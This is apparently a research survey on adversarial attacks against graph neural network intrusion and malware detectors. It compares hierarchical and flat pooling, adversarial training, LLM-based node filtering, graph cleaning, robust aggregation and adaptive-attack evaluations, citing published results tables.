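| Galli and colleagues, chosen flows | Gradients, full test graph | Benign flows chosen with an explainer | CTU-13 | Share of detection rate lost | LineGraphSAGE: 42%, against 30% for random flows |
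| Mouzaoui and colleagues | Full graph, error after each trial | 50 chosen connections | BoT-IoT | False positive rate | E-GraphSAGE: 2% to 16% |
| Xu, Hao and colleagues | White-box, full graph | 50 covering accesses | Hospital logs | Whole attack hidden | 25% to 77% |
| Wang and colleagues | White-box | 10 covering connections | LANL, OpTC, company traffic | Whole attack hidden | LANL 100%, OpTC 28–100%, company 0–4% |
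| Xu, Li and colleagues | Control of one training participant | Poisoned logs and model update | LANL | Malicious edges missed | EULER: 9.3% with norm bounding, up to 40.6% without |
| Zhan and colleagues | Black-box | 20% injected nodes | Merged dataset | Precision and detection rate | E-GraphSAGE: precision 94% to 80%, detection rate 83% to 84% |

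## Does hierarchical pooling make a detector harder to fool?

Published evidence doesn't show that hierarchical pooling makes a detector harder to fool. Researchers have attacked networks that use it, but mostly on graphs of molecules, proteins and social networks. In the closest comparison, networks that pooled by dropping nodes did about as badly under attack as those with simpler pooling. Hierarchical pooling helps a model classify a whole graph, such as a molecule or a program, but most GNN intrusion detectors classify single edges or nodes.

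Security papers add to the confusion by using "hierarchical" for several unrelated things, such as the ranking of nodes in Zhou and colleagues' attack.

### Flat pooling

Graphs differ in size, but a classifier needs an input of fixed length. Flat pooling combines all the node embeddings into one vector in a single step, by taking the sum, average or maximum of each number. Suppose a graph has three nodes with the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1:

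| Pooling | Original graph | After adding a node at 0.1 | After adding a node at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.7 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The maximum ignores the added node at 0.1, but a single extreme node can determine it.

### Merging nodes or dropping them

*A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divides hierarchical pooling methods into node clustering and node dropping. Both usually alternate with message passing.

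Clustering merges groups of nodes into "supernodes". Let X hold the node embeddings, L the links between nodes, and S the assignment of nodes to clusters. The usual formulas for the smaller graph are

X′ = SᵀX and L′ = SᵀLS

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. The first formula adds up the embeddings in each cluster, and the second adds up the links within and between clusters.

Take the four-record flow graph from the first section, which links A to B, C and D, and E to D. Give A to E the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4, and put A, B and C in cluster 1 and D and E in cluster 2. The cluster totals are 2.4 and 0.6, or 0.8 and 0.3 as averages. The new links are:

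| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 2 |

Cluster 1 contains two links, and the formula counts each in both directions, which gives 4. The 1 represents the link from A to D. In practice the network learns the assignment, and in methods such as DiffPool a node can belong partly to several clusters.

Node dropping instead scores every node and keeps only the k with the highest scores. It needs less computation than clustering but can lose more information about the graph as a whole.

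### Arguments for and against

Clustering could dilute a disturbance. If an attacker lowers B's value from 0.8 to 0.2 in the example, the average of cluster 1 falls only from 0.8 to 0.6. Wang, Luo and colleagues recommend combining neighbours' features because it makes a supernode depend less on any one outlier. Node dropping could remove the disturbance altogether if the attacker's additions get low scores.

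But the grouping and the scores depend on the graph, so an attacker can change them too. If an added connection leads the network to move D into cluster 1, the cluster averages change from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.65 and 0.4, even though no node's value has changed.

Dropping nodes can cause even more abrupt changes. If a network keeps the two highest-scoring nodes, and A, D and B score 5, 3.1 and 3.0, it keeps A and D. Lowering D's score to 2.9 makes it keep A and B instead, so the next stage doesn't receive D's embedding.

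In intrusion detection, malicious records are usually a small minority, so pooling that averages away small disturbances may also average away a small attack.

### The 2020 attack on pooling networks

In *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked the pooling step that chooses which nodes to keep. They trained a surrogate model with one pooling layer and altered graphs so that the surrogate would score important nodes lower and keep the wrong ones. They then tested the altered graphs on two other networks, SAG and HGP-SL. Both drop low-scoring nodes, and HGP-SL also learns new links between the nodes it keeps.

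The six datasets contain graphs of proteins and chemical compounds, each with two classes. The table shows accuracy on the original graphs, after random changes, and after the targeted attack, which altered about 5% of the nodes:

| Dataset | SAG: original | Random | Targeted | HGP-SL: original | Random | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 76.0% | 64.4% | 55.4% | 80.0% | 66.1% | 57.1% |
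| Mutagenicity | 76.3% | 66.4% | 43.3% | 81.6% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| ER_MD | 70.6% | 60.0% | 47.8% | 78.3% | 62.2% | 50.0% |
| DHFR | 72.7% | 68.1% | 63.6% | 75.3% | 68.1% | 63.6% |
| AIDS | 95.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 98.5% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| BZR | 87.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% |

On average, the targeted attack lowered the accuracy of SAG by 16 percentage points and HGP-SL by 18, about twice as much as random changes did. Some of the smaller differences mean little. BZR has 405 graphs, of which about 40 were for testing, so SAG's drop of 2.5 points there amounts to one more misclassified graph.

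Accuracy fell quickly until the attack had changed about 5% of the edges, then hardly fell further. Tang and colleagues infer that a few nodes hold most of the information about a graph's hierarchy. Changing edges did more harm than changing node features on the two datasets where they tested both.

The attack had advantages that an intruder would lack. It could delete edges as well as add them, and its surrogate was trained on the same graphs as the two target networks. Tang and colleagues did not run the attack on a network with flat pooling, so their results show that networks with hierarchical pooling can fail badly, but not whether that pooling made them easier or harder to fool.

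### How flat pooling compares

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues provide much of the missing comparison in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained two-layer graph convolutional networks that differed only in their pooling method. The methods included flat pooling, three node-dropping methods (SAG, TopK and PAN), and their own, RS-Pool.

They then attacked the networks by changing up to 30% of each graph's edges. The table averages their results for the gradient-based attack over all eight datasets, which cover proteins, molecules, social networks and images:

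| Pooling | Type | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Flat | 67.0% | 40.3% |
| Average | Flat | 64.9% | 39.0% |
| Maximum | Flat | 65.2% | 35.5% |
| SAG | Node dropping | 65.7% | 41.4% |
| TopK | Node dropping | 66.3% | 34.9% |
| PAN | Node dropping | 67.4% | 36.8% |
| RS-Pool | Singular | 68.0% | 48.7% |

On average, SAG did slightly better than the flat methods and TopK slightly worse, but the results differed widely between datasets. On the image graphs, TopK's accuracy fell to 54.6%, while average pooling kept 84.1%. On the protein dataset DD, SAG's accuracy fell to 9.0%, but the flat methods did no better than 12.6%, so SAG's failure on DD in the 2020 study isn't good evidence that node dropping is especially fragile.

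This comparison leaves much of hierarchical pooling untested. It includes no clustering methods, and its network has only two message-passing layers, which limits how many times it can shrink a graph.

### Bounds on the damage

Ennadir and colleagues also calculated limits on how far a feature attack can move a graph's pooled vector. For a graph convolutional network, the limits γ are:

- Sum: γ = K · Σŵ · ε
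- Average: γ = K · (Σŵ / n) · ε
- Maximum: γ = √min(n, d) · K · max(ŵ) · ε

Here ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and K is the product of the sizes (norms) of the network's weight matrices. The graph has n nodes, and each final embedding has length d. The term ŵ is the normalised number of paths from a node to others within the network's reach, so it is larger for nodes whose features can spread further.

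For a graph with 100 nodes, embeddings of 64 numbers and ŵ = 1 at every node, the limits are 100Kε for the sum, Kε for the average and 8Kε for the maximum. In experiments on two protein datasets, the distance between the original and altered vectors was also largest for the sum and smallest for the average.

However, a smaller change in the pooled output doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions. For graphs of equal size, average pooling is sum pooling divided by the number of nodes, and a later layer can undo the division with larger weights. The accuracy results fit this objection. Under gradient-based feature attacks, sum pooling did better than average pooling on two datasets, worse on two and equally well on one.

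The bounds also describe the expected effect over all permitted changes, rather than the worst effect. Ennadir and colleagues argue that this still gives some insight into the worst case, but a low average can hide a few very damaging changes.

### Singular pooling

RS-Pool, short for Robust Singular Pooling, represents the graph by the main direction of its node embeddings. If H is the table of embeddings, the result is

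τ · v₁(H)

where v₁ is the table's dominant right singular vector, and τ is a chosen scale.

Suppose two nodes each have the embedding (2, 0) and a third has (0, 1). The dominant direction is (1, 0). Adding another node at (0, 1) moves the average from (1.33, 0.33) to (1, 0.5) but doesn't change the dominant direction. The idea is that a small attack changes the minor directions but not the dominant one.

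The protection has a limit. In the example, the direction stays at (1, 0) until there are more than eight nodes at (0, 1), then switches completely. The bound for RS-Pool reflects this dependence on how clearly one direction dominates:

γ = √2 · τ · K · Σŵ² · ε / (σ₁ − σ₂)

The singular values σ₁ and σ₂ measure the strength of the two main directions. When they are close, the bound is very loose. A second bound always applies, since two vectors of length τ are at most 2τ apart. Lowering τ reduced the attacks' success rate in the experiments, but beyond a certain point it also reduced accuracy on unaltered graphs.

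RS-Pool had the highest accuracy under the gradient-based attack on all eight datasets, and in 22 of the 24 combinations of dataset and attack. Its largest lead was on DD, where it kept 30.4% accuracy and the next best method kept 16.6%, but 30.4% is still worse than guessing between two classes. On the social network dataset IMDB-B, it led SAG and average pooling by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

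RS-Pool is a flat method, so its success is not evidence for hierarchical pooling. It might also work poorly for intrusion detection, because if most nodes in a traffic graph are benign, the dominant direction may describe ordinary traffic and leave out the attack.

### Clustering under random noise

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested both kinds of hierarchical pooling, clustering and node dropping, against random changes rather than changes chosen by an attacker. They compared eight methods on four molecule and protein datasets, altering edges or hiding node features with 50% probability. They concluded that clustering was generally more robust.

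The advantage is less clear when set against accuracy before the noise. These are averages for NCI1, a set of molecules:

| Method | No noise | Edges added | Edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (three methods) | 75.5% | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Node dropping (five methods) | 72.7% | 68.8% | 65.6% |

Clustering led by 3.7 points when edges were added, but it had already led by 2.8 without noise. When edges were removed, the clustering methods lost more accuracy than the node-dropping ones. For removed edges, each of the three clustering methods has the same results on NCI1 as on another dataset, NCI109, down to the margins of error, so one set of figures may be a copying mistake.

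The noise tests did not include flat pooling either, so they cannot show whether clustering is better than not shrinking the graph at all.

### AH-EAT: two stages of detection

AH-EAT, the network traffic detector by Yan and colleagues discussed earlier, has "hierarchical" in its full name, but its hierarchy is in the labels, and it doesn't merge or drop any nodes. It first separates malicious flow records from benign ones, then identifies the type of attack for the malicious ones.

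Yan and colleagues removed parts of AH-EAT one at a time and attacked each version by changing traffic features. The table shows the share of altered records that each version misclassified. Each version had to identify the type of attack on BoT-IoT, but only separate attacks from benign traffic on UNSW-NB15.

| Version | BoT-IoT | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.85% | 2.64% |
| Without attention | 17.97% | 2.88% |
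| Without two-stage detection | 21.82% | 3.98% |
| Without adversarial training | 27.19% | 88.03% |

Removing the two-stage design had much less effect than removing adversarial training, though the 88.03% figure may be a mistake, as noted earlier. Most of the complete detector's remaining errors on BoT-IoT were not caused by the attack. The detector misclassified 18.54% of unaltered records (81.46% accuracy), and the attack apparently added only about 0.3 percentage points.

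Yan and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about adversarial training and, to a small extent, two-stage detection. They provide none about pooling.

### MalGraph and MalHAPGNN: detectors for malicious programs

Pooling suits malware detection better, where the task is usually to decide whether a whole program is malicious. *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (2023) notes that most work on graph-based malware detection uses whole-graph classification.

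*MalGraph* (Ling, Wu and colleagues) represents a Windows program as a two-level graph. The upper level shows which functions call which others. On the lower level, each function the programmer wrote has its own graph of the possible paths through its instructions. MalGraph applies flat maximum pooling to each lower graph to get one vector per function, then to the upper graph to get one vector for the program. The hierarchy comes from the program's structure, and the network doesn't learn which nodes to merge or keep.

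Ling and colleagues tested MalGraph and several other detectors with a black-box attack from a 2020 security competition, which changes program files without breaking them. For each detector, they started with up to 1,000 malicious programs that it had correctly flagged. The table shows the share that escaped:

| Detector | False positive rate | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
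| MalGraph | 1% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 12.9% | 24.1% |
| MAGIC | 1% | 42.6% | 93.0% |
| MalConv, one version | 1% | 44.3% | 86.5% |

MalGraph was clearly the most robust of the four detectors to this attack, although it was easier to evade at the threshold that produced fewer false alarms. The other three were MalConv, which reads a program's raw bytes; MAGIC, which uses a graph of the program's instruction paths; and EMBER, which uses hand-designed features and missed nearly all of the altered programs.

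MalGraph may be harder to fool than MAGIC for reasons other than pooling, since the two detectors also differ in their graphs, features and network design. Ling and colleagues point out that adding junk bytes to the end of a file leaves MalGraph's graph unchanged, but this can't be the whole explanation because it should apply to MAGIC's graph too.

Ling and colleagues tested versions of MalGraph with just one of the two levels, but only on unaltered programs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the complete model detected 96% of malware and the single-level versions about 60%. These results support using both levels for ordinary detection, but they don't show which part of the model resisted the attack. Researchers have also tested newer attacks on MalGraph, including one in *PhantomCall* (2026), so its low evasion rates may not hold against current methods.

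*MalHAPGNN* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses hierarchical pooling in the usual sense. The network scores the functions in a program's call graph by their number of links, their features, and how much they differ from their neighbours. It keeps the top-scoring functions, learns new links so that the smaller graph stays connected, and repeats the process.

The detector was 99.57% accurate at separating malicious from benign programs and 98.90% accurate at sorting malware into nine families. With embeddings of 256 numbers, increasing the number of stages from one to five raised accuracy on the first task from 96.28% to 99.57%. Each stage also adds a message-passing layer, so pooling may not account for all of the improvement.

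Guo and colleagues use hierarchical pooling in their detector, MalHAPGNN. They argue that the way it learns links makes it more robust to noise and to variations in the graph, but they tested it only on unaltered programs, not against adversarial attacks. Their results therefore don't show whether it is hard to fool.

### Could it work for single connections?

An intrusion detector that merges nodes A, B and C into one supernode can no longer identify which of their connections is malicious. To label individual nodes, a network has to restore the original graph after shrinking it. Wang, Luo and colleagues did this with a graph U-Net, which shrinks the graph in stages, then expands it again, copying detailed embeddings from the shrinking stages to the expanding ones.

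Copying node embeddings around the pooling layers helps accuracy but weakens the case that pooling makes a detector harder to fool. If an added connection has already distorted a node's embedding, the copy has the same distortion and bypasses pooling.

On most of the datasets, which were mainly citation graphs and websites, a network without pooling classified nodes about as well as most networks with pooling. Some pooling methods did much better on three small website graphs, but six of the eleven methods ran out of memory or time on one large citation graph. That could be a problem for traffic graphs, since the Neris test graph in Venturi and colleagues' study has over 200,000 nodes.

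Randomly adding edges to the citation graph Cora also lowered the pooled networks' accuracy, from about 89% to between 70% and 76%, while randomly removing edges lowered it only to about 85%. The drop from added edges is more relevant to intrusion detection because an intruder can usually add connections but not remove them. Wang, Luo and colleagues did not report how the unpooled network performed under the same noise, so it is unclear whether pooling reduced the damage, increased it or had no effect.

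A detector could classify all the traffic in a short time window as one graph instead of labeling single connections. Pooling would then fit the task, but an alert would indicate only that something in the window looked malicious.

None of these studies compared the same intrusion detector with and without hierarchical pooling on attacked network traffic. Such a test would need to add realistic connections and report both false alarms and missed attacks, because pooling could reduce one and increase the other.

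## Which other defences have been tested, and how well?

Adversarial training has the best published results against added connections. Galli and colleagues used it to raise one botnet detector's average detection rate under attack from 2.7% to 92.6%, with no loss of F1 on clean traffic. But the attacks in their test closely resembled the training examples, and the attacker did not try to get around the defence. Two other defences, a language model filter and a detector called AEDGNN, have been tested on network traffic, but the evidence for them is weaker. Most remaining methods come from research on citation graphs, where attackers who knew how a defence worked often defeated it.

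### Adversarial training with copied flows

Galli and colleagues first presented their defence at a 2025 conference. It changes only the data from which E-GraphSAGE learns, so the finished detector has the same design as before and should run at the same speed. Training has two phases:

1. **Warm-up.** The detector trains for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on the clean flow graph. It learns to separate attacks from ordinary traffic before it sees anything altered, because altered data at the start could make training unstable.
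2. **Hardening.** Training continues for another 100 epochs from the weights already learned. Galli and colleagues copy benign flow records, replace both endpoints with rarely connected nodes, and add the copies to the training graph. The copies keep their traffic statistics.

The amount of altered data grows during hardening. A setting called the perturbation intensity starts at 1 and rises by 1 every 20 epochs, up to 5. Galli and colleagues stopped there because they found that larger changes did not help and could harm performance on clean traffic.

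They define rarely connected nodes as those below the first percentile of the degree distribution. Every node has at least one flow record, and the published counts imply that at least 30% of the nodes in the Menti training graph have exactly one, so the first percentile there is one record and no node falls below it. The copies probably go to nodes with a single record, which could be a large part of the graph.

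The toy example from the first section suggests why this might work. Suppose a malicious record at 0.9 is the only one at its source node. Adding a copied benign record at 0.1 to that node lowers the average to 0.5, but the malicious record keeps its "attack" label. With enough such cases, the detector should learn that a mixed average can still belong to an attack.

The malicious record's other endpoint may help too. E-GraphSAGE represents an edge by joining the vectors of its two endpoints. The attacker's extra flows mostly go to other destinations, so the average at the original destination hardly changes, and a hardened detector could learn to rely more on that destination's vector. Galli and colleagues did not test either explanation or compare rarely connected nodes with randomly chosen ones.

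### How much adversarial training helped

On clean traffic, the hardened detectors did about as well as the originals:

| Dataset | F1: original | F1: hardened | Precision: original | Precision: hardened | Detection rate: original | Detection rate: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| ToN-IoT | 0.994 | 0.995 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.7% |

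The averages don't show that precision fell for the Virut botnet, from 97.9% to 94.7%, while the detection rate rose from 91.3% to 94.4%. With 6,469 malicious records in the test set, about 200 more attacks were detected, but false alarms rose by about 215, to nearly three times the previous number.

Galli and colleagues then repeated the random-addition attacks of Venturi and colleagues. For the Menti botnet with added benign flows, the hardened detector caught an average of 92.6% of the 565 malicious records in the test set, or about 523, while the original detector caught about 15. Since these averages cover five attack strengths, the hardened detector must have caught at least 63% of the records at every strength.

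The detector for Menti improved the most. Galli and colleagues also single out the detectors for Rbot, Murlo, DDoS and password attacks as clearly improved. The other eight of the 13 detectors, including those for Neris and Virut, had less striking gains. No hardened detector caught every malicious record, and the one for Neris missed 16% of them even on clean traffic.

The main reason for caution is that the training examples resemble the most damaging test attack. Both use copied benign records with unchanged statistics. In training, these records appear at nodes with few connections. In the attack, they appear at compromised nodes, most of which also have few connections in the botnet graphs. Galli and colleagues themselves warn that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks that resemble its examples, and that it can create a false sense of security.

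The tests with added malicious flows and new hosts are somewhat more independent, because hardening used neither malicious copies nor new nodes. The hardened detectors generally did better in these tests too. But Galli and colleagues give no figures for the gains, and new hosts had little effect on the original detectors until the attacker added more than 100.

All of these attackers add traffic at random. In GIANT, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the attacker chooses the endpoints and statistics of the added flows, which would make it a harder test. Galli and colleagues also report only the detection rate under attack, so the results don't show whether hardening helps against an attacker who wants to cause false alarms, like the one Mouzaoui and colleagues studied.

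### A language model as a filter

Zhan and colleagues tried to clean the graph before running the detector. They gave a large language model a description of one node at a time and asked how suspicious the node looked. They then deleted the nodes the model flagged, along with all their connections, and ran CAGN-GAT Fusion on the remaining graph.

They tested this on a graph of 100 nodes with 20 injected ones, and on a graph of 1,000 nodes with 200 injected ones:

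| Model | Correct flags, small graph | Wrong flags, small graph | F1, small graph | Correct flags, large graph | Wrong flags, large graph | F1, large graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 0.720 | – | – | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 14 | 0.770 | 197 | 58 | 0.838 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 20 | 35 | 0.815 | 200 | 69 | 0.834 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 14 | 0.655 | 35 | 58 | 0.728 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 2 | 0.661 | 0 | 164 | 0.673 |
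| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 40 | 0.608 | – | – | – |

F1 rose with GPT-4o and LLaMA 4 and fell with the other three models. The gains were less than 0.02 on the larger graph, compared with 0.05 and 0.095 on the smaller one.

The baseline makes even these gains hard to interpret. Zhan and colleagues planned to compare the clean, attacked and filtered graphs, but the published results have only one row besides the filtered ones. *Enhancing GNN Robustness for Network Intrusion Detection via Agent-based Analysis* (Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi, 2025), a poster about the same experiment, labels that row "Clean". Without a score for the attacked graph before filtering, we cannot tell how much of the attack's damage the filter repaired.

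If the baseline is the clean graph, the filtered graphs scored higher than an unattacked graph. This may be because deleting a node also deletes its flow records from the test. GPT-4o wrongly removed 14 of the 100 original nodes in the small graph, and LLaMA 4 wrongly removed 35. If those nodes' traffic was hard to classify, removing it would raise the score without improving the detector. On a real network, deleting a machine's traffic could also hide an attack on that machine.

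It is also unclear how much help the language models got. Zhan and colleagues write that each node's summary distinguished original connections from those linked to "synthetic attack infrastructure", and emphasised the amount of incoming synthetic traffic. The prompt printed in their appendix contains no such labels. The prompt's instructions are to compare a node's traffic statistics with its neighbours' and look for inconsistencies. The labels could have been in the text inserted into the space left for the node's own traffic and connections.

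If the injected nodes were labelled as synthetic, the models had information that no real defender has, because an intruder's traffic carries no such label. The experiment would then mainly show that some models can use the label. GPT-4o and LLaMA 4 found nearly every injected node, which is consistent with this. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku found none of the 200 in the larger graph, so the label, if there was one, did not make the task trivial for every model.

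In the paper, the model looks for original machines that the attack has targeted, but in the poster it looks for the injected nodes. The counts fit the poster's description better, because the number of correct flags never exceeds the number of injected nodes. The paper also lists a "recall" of 0.96 for DeepSeek R1, which correctly flagged only one node, so the recall column must measure something other than the share of injected nodes found.

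Newer models have superseded all five of these and might filter better, so the ranking in the table is weak evidence of what the method could do today. The problems with the baseline and the possible labels do not depend on the model, though. Expense and speed were also obstacles. A call to GPT-4o cost about $0.05, or roughly $60 for one call per node on the larger attacked graph. DeepSeek R1 took about a minute per prompt, or 20 hours for the same graph if the prompts run one after another.

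### AEDGNN

*On adversarial attack detection in intrusion detection system with graph neural network* presents AEDGNN, a version of E-GraphSAGE that trains without labels. It uses deep graph infomax, which trains the network to maximise the information shared between the embeddings of individual parts of the graph and a summary of the whole graph.

AEDGNN's accuracy was only 0.02% to 1.53% higher than that of classic machine learning models on normal samples from CIC-IDS2018, compared with 26% to 59% higher on adversarial samples.

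If these gains are in percentage points, AEDGNN's accuracy on the adversarial samples was at least 59%, and the weakest classic model's was at most 41%.

The study's "traditional" attacks were probably feature attacks, since adding connections elsewhere in the graph would not affect a classic model that processes each record separately. E-GraphSAGE with ordinary supervised training had already withstood the fixed feature changes that Venturi and colleagues tried. The study reports gains only over classic models, not over that version of E-GraphSAGE, so it doesn't show whether AEDGNN's training method adds any robustness. The gains are also not evidence that AEDGNN would resist added connections, the attack that did the most damage to E-GraphSAGE.

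### Cleaning the graph

Graph cleaning removes suspicious links before or during classification. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes several versions. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes whose features have too little in common. If one paper in a citation graph contains the keywords "network", "traffic" and "graph", and another contains "traffic", "graph" and "attack", they share two of four distinct keywords, so their similarity is 0.5. Jaccard-GCN would delete a link between papers with no shared keywords, because their similarity is 0. SVD-GCN replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps only its broad patterns.

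*GNNGuard* (2020) gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours in each round of message passing. In one of its tests, an attack cut a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 83.4% to 38.5%, and GNNGuard raised it to 71.5%. SVD-GCN reached 59.5% in the same test.

These methods don't transfer easily to network traffic. E-GraphSAGE starts every node in the flow graph with the same vector, so all endpoints look identical and Jaccard-GCN's test would find nothing to delete. The test could work on a line graph, whose nodes carry traffic statistics, and might cut the links between a malicious record and the benign ones added as camouflage. But ordinary machines also exchange very different kinds of traffic, and cutting those links would remove the context the graph was meant to provide. Galli and colleagues raise a similar objection to cleaning in general, and add that it often depends on knowing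 the attack in advance.

The closest test on network data used a graph of internet domains. *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection* (2023) presents MintA, an attack that disguises several malicious domains at once. The study applied Jaccard-GCN, a graph-cleaning defence, to the altered graph and counted any domain the defence removed as malicious. MintA generally got past the defence, though cleaning reduced its success more when the attack had changed links than when it had changed features. The paper presents this as evidence that MintA withstands graph cleaning. The result is only a rough guide to intrusion detection, because the nodes and links in domain graphs represent different things from those in flow graphs.

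### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation keeps all the links but replaces the average with a summary that a few unusual neighbours cannot move far. The median is the simplest example:

| Records at the node | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Four at 0.9, one added at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| One at 0.9, one added at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One at 0.9, two added at 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.1 |

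Median aggregation resists an added benign record when most of a node's records are malicious. When most are benign, it does worse than the average because it ignores the malicious records completely. This is a serious weakness for botnet graphs like Menti's, where most compromised nodes have only one malicious record. Robust aggregation looks better suited to attacks such as DoS, which involve many malicious records per node, but the detectors for those attacks already withstood added benign flows.

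*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) uses a smoother version of the median called the Soft Medoid, which gives more weight to neighbours near the centre of the group. Under strong attacks on citation graphs, it clearly outperformed most other defences, though SVD-GCN matched it against Nettack, the attack SVD-GCN was designed to stop. The study prepared its attacks on an ordinary graph convolutional network and then tested the defended networks on the altered graphs, so the attacks were not adapted to the defences.

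Galli and colleagues say that defences that change the neural network's design usually add a lot of computation, which could delay alerts. They also note that few defences of any kind have been designed for intrusion detection or tested on it.

### Why a defence must face an informed attacker

Many defences rely on one property that separates an attacker's links from genuine ones. Early attacks on citation graphs tended to link dissimilar papers, so deleting such links removed much of the damage. But an attacker who knows about the filter can use only links that pass it. An attack designed with the defence in mind like this is called adaptive. A defence that has been tested only against older attacks may have done well because those attacks followed patterns that an attacker can easily avoid.

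Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for graph neural networks and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. They recall that defences for image classifiers had similar problems earlier, when one study bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images and another broke seven of the nine defences it examined.

Before running any experiments, they chose seven defences to attack, usually the most cited of each type. These included Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average with a softened median. Each attack used full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence.

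Every defence lost a large part of its reported advantage. Most did no better or only slightly better than an ordinary graph convolutional network, and some did worse. SVD-GCN's accuracy on a citation graph fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. Attacks on the whole test set of a trained network changed only 5% of the edges.

These results are a reason for caution about intrusion detectors' defences, but they don't refute Galli and colleagues' method. Mujkanovic and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial training. The attackers in their tests could also delete links and change them anywhere in the graph, whereas an intruder can mostly just add connections from compromised machines.

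Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and data, and that weaker attacks are worth testing too. But it is much easier to know how a defence generally works than to know a particular detector's weights. Galli and colleagues, for example, have published both their method and their code. A defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it could stop working once it becomes popular.

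A defence that withstands a strong adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. A robustness certificate, by contrast, guarantees that no change within a stated limit will alter a prediction. *EvA* (2025) describes a common way to get one, called randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a majority vote, and the certificate covers only changes too small to overturn the majority.

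### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on general graphs has begun to include informed attackers, but not consistently. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs, none made from network traffic. GNNGuard did well. When one edge was changed in the citation graph Cora, an ordinary graph convolutional network misclassified 13% to 32% of the targeted nodes, depending on the attack, while GNNGuard misclassified 6% to 8%. The attacks also worked less well on nodes with many connections, as attacks on traffic graphs tend to do.

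This looks more encouraging than the 2023 results, but Ngo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat a particular defence, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's method. They aimed one existing attack directly at the defended models, and it did only slightly better than the version aimed at a surrogate. Mujkanovic and colleagues redesigned their attacks for each defence, which may explain why they found much larger losses.

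*RGDM* (2026) includes a more direct test, which combines RGDM, a method that generates extra graph structures for training, with an existing defence called SG-GSR. The attacker knew about RGDM and changed 25% of the edges in the final training graph, after RGDM had added its structures. RGDM still improved SG-GSR's accuracy by 3.9% on the citation graph Citeseer. *RGDM* presents this as evidence of robustness to the attacks it tested, at that one strength, and not as certification against every white-box attack.

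*GPromptShield* (2026) describes a method that trains a detector on adversarially generated links, so that it learns to recognise links unlike those in the original graph. An attacker would then have to imitate genuine links more generally, rather than avoid one known rule. But the method still depends on its training examples, and new attacks might not resemble them.

No published study appears to have tested a defended GNN intrusion detector against an attacker who knew about the defence and could add connections. AH-EAT, the adversarially trained detector, may come closest because it was tested against projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, but those tests changed only traffic statistics, not connections. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the attacker injected nodes but did not try to make them look ordinary to the language model, which an attacker who knew about the filter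 for unusual nodes would have a clear reason to do.
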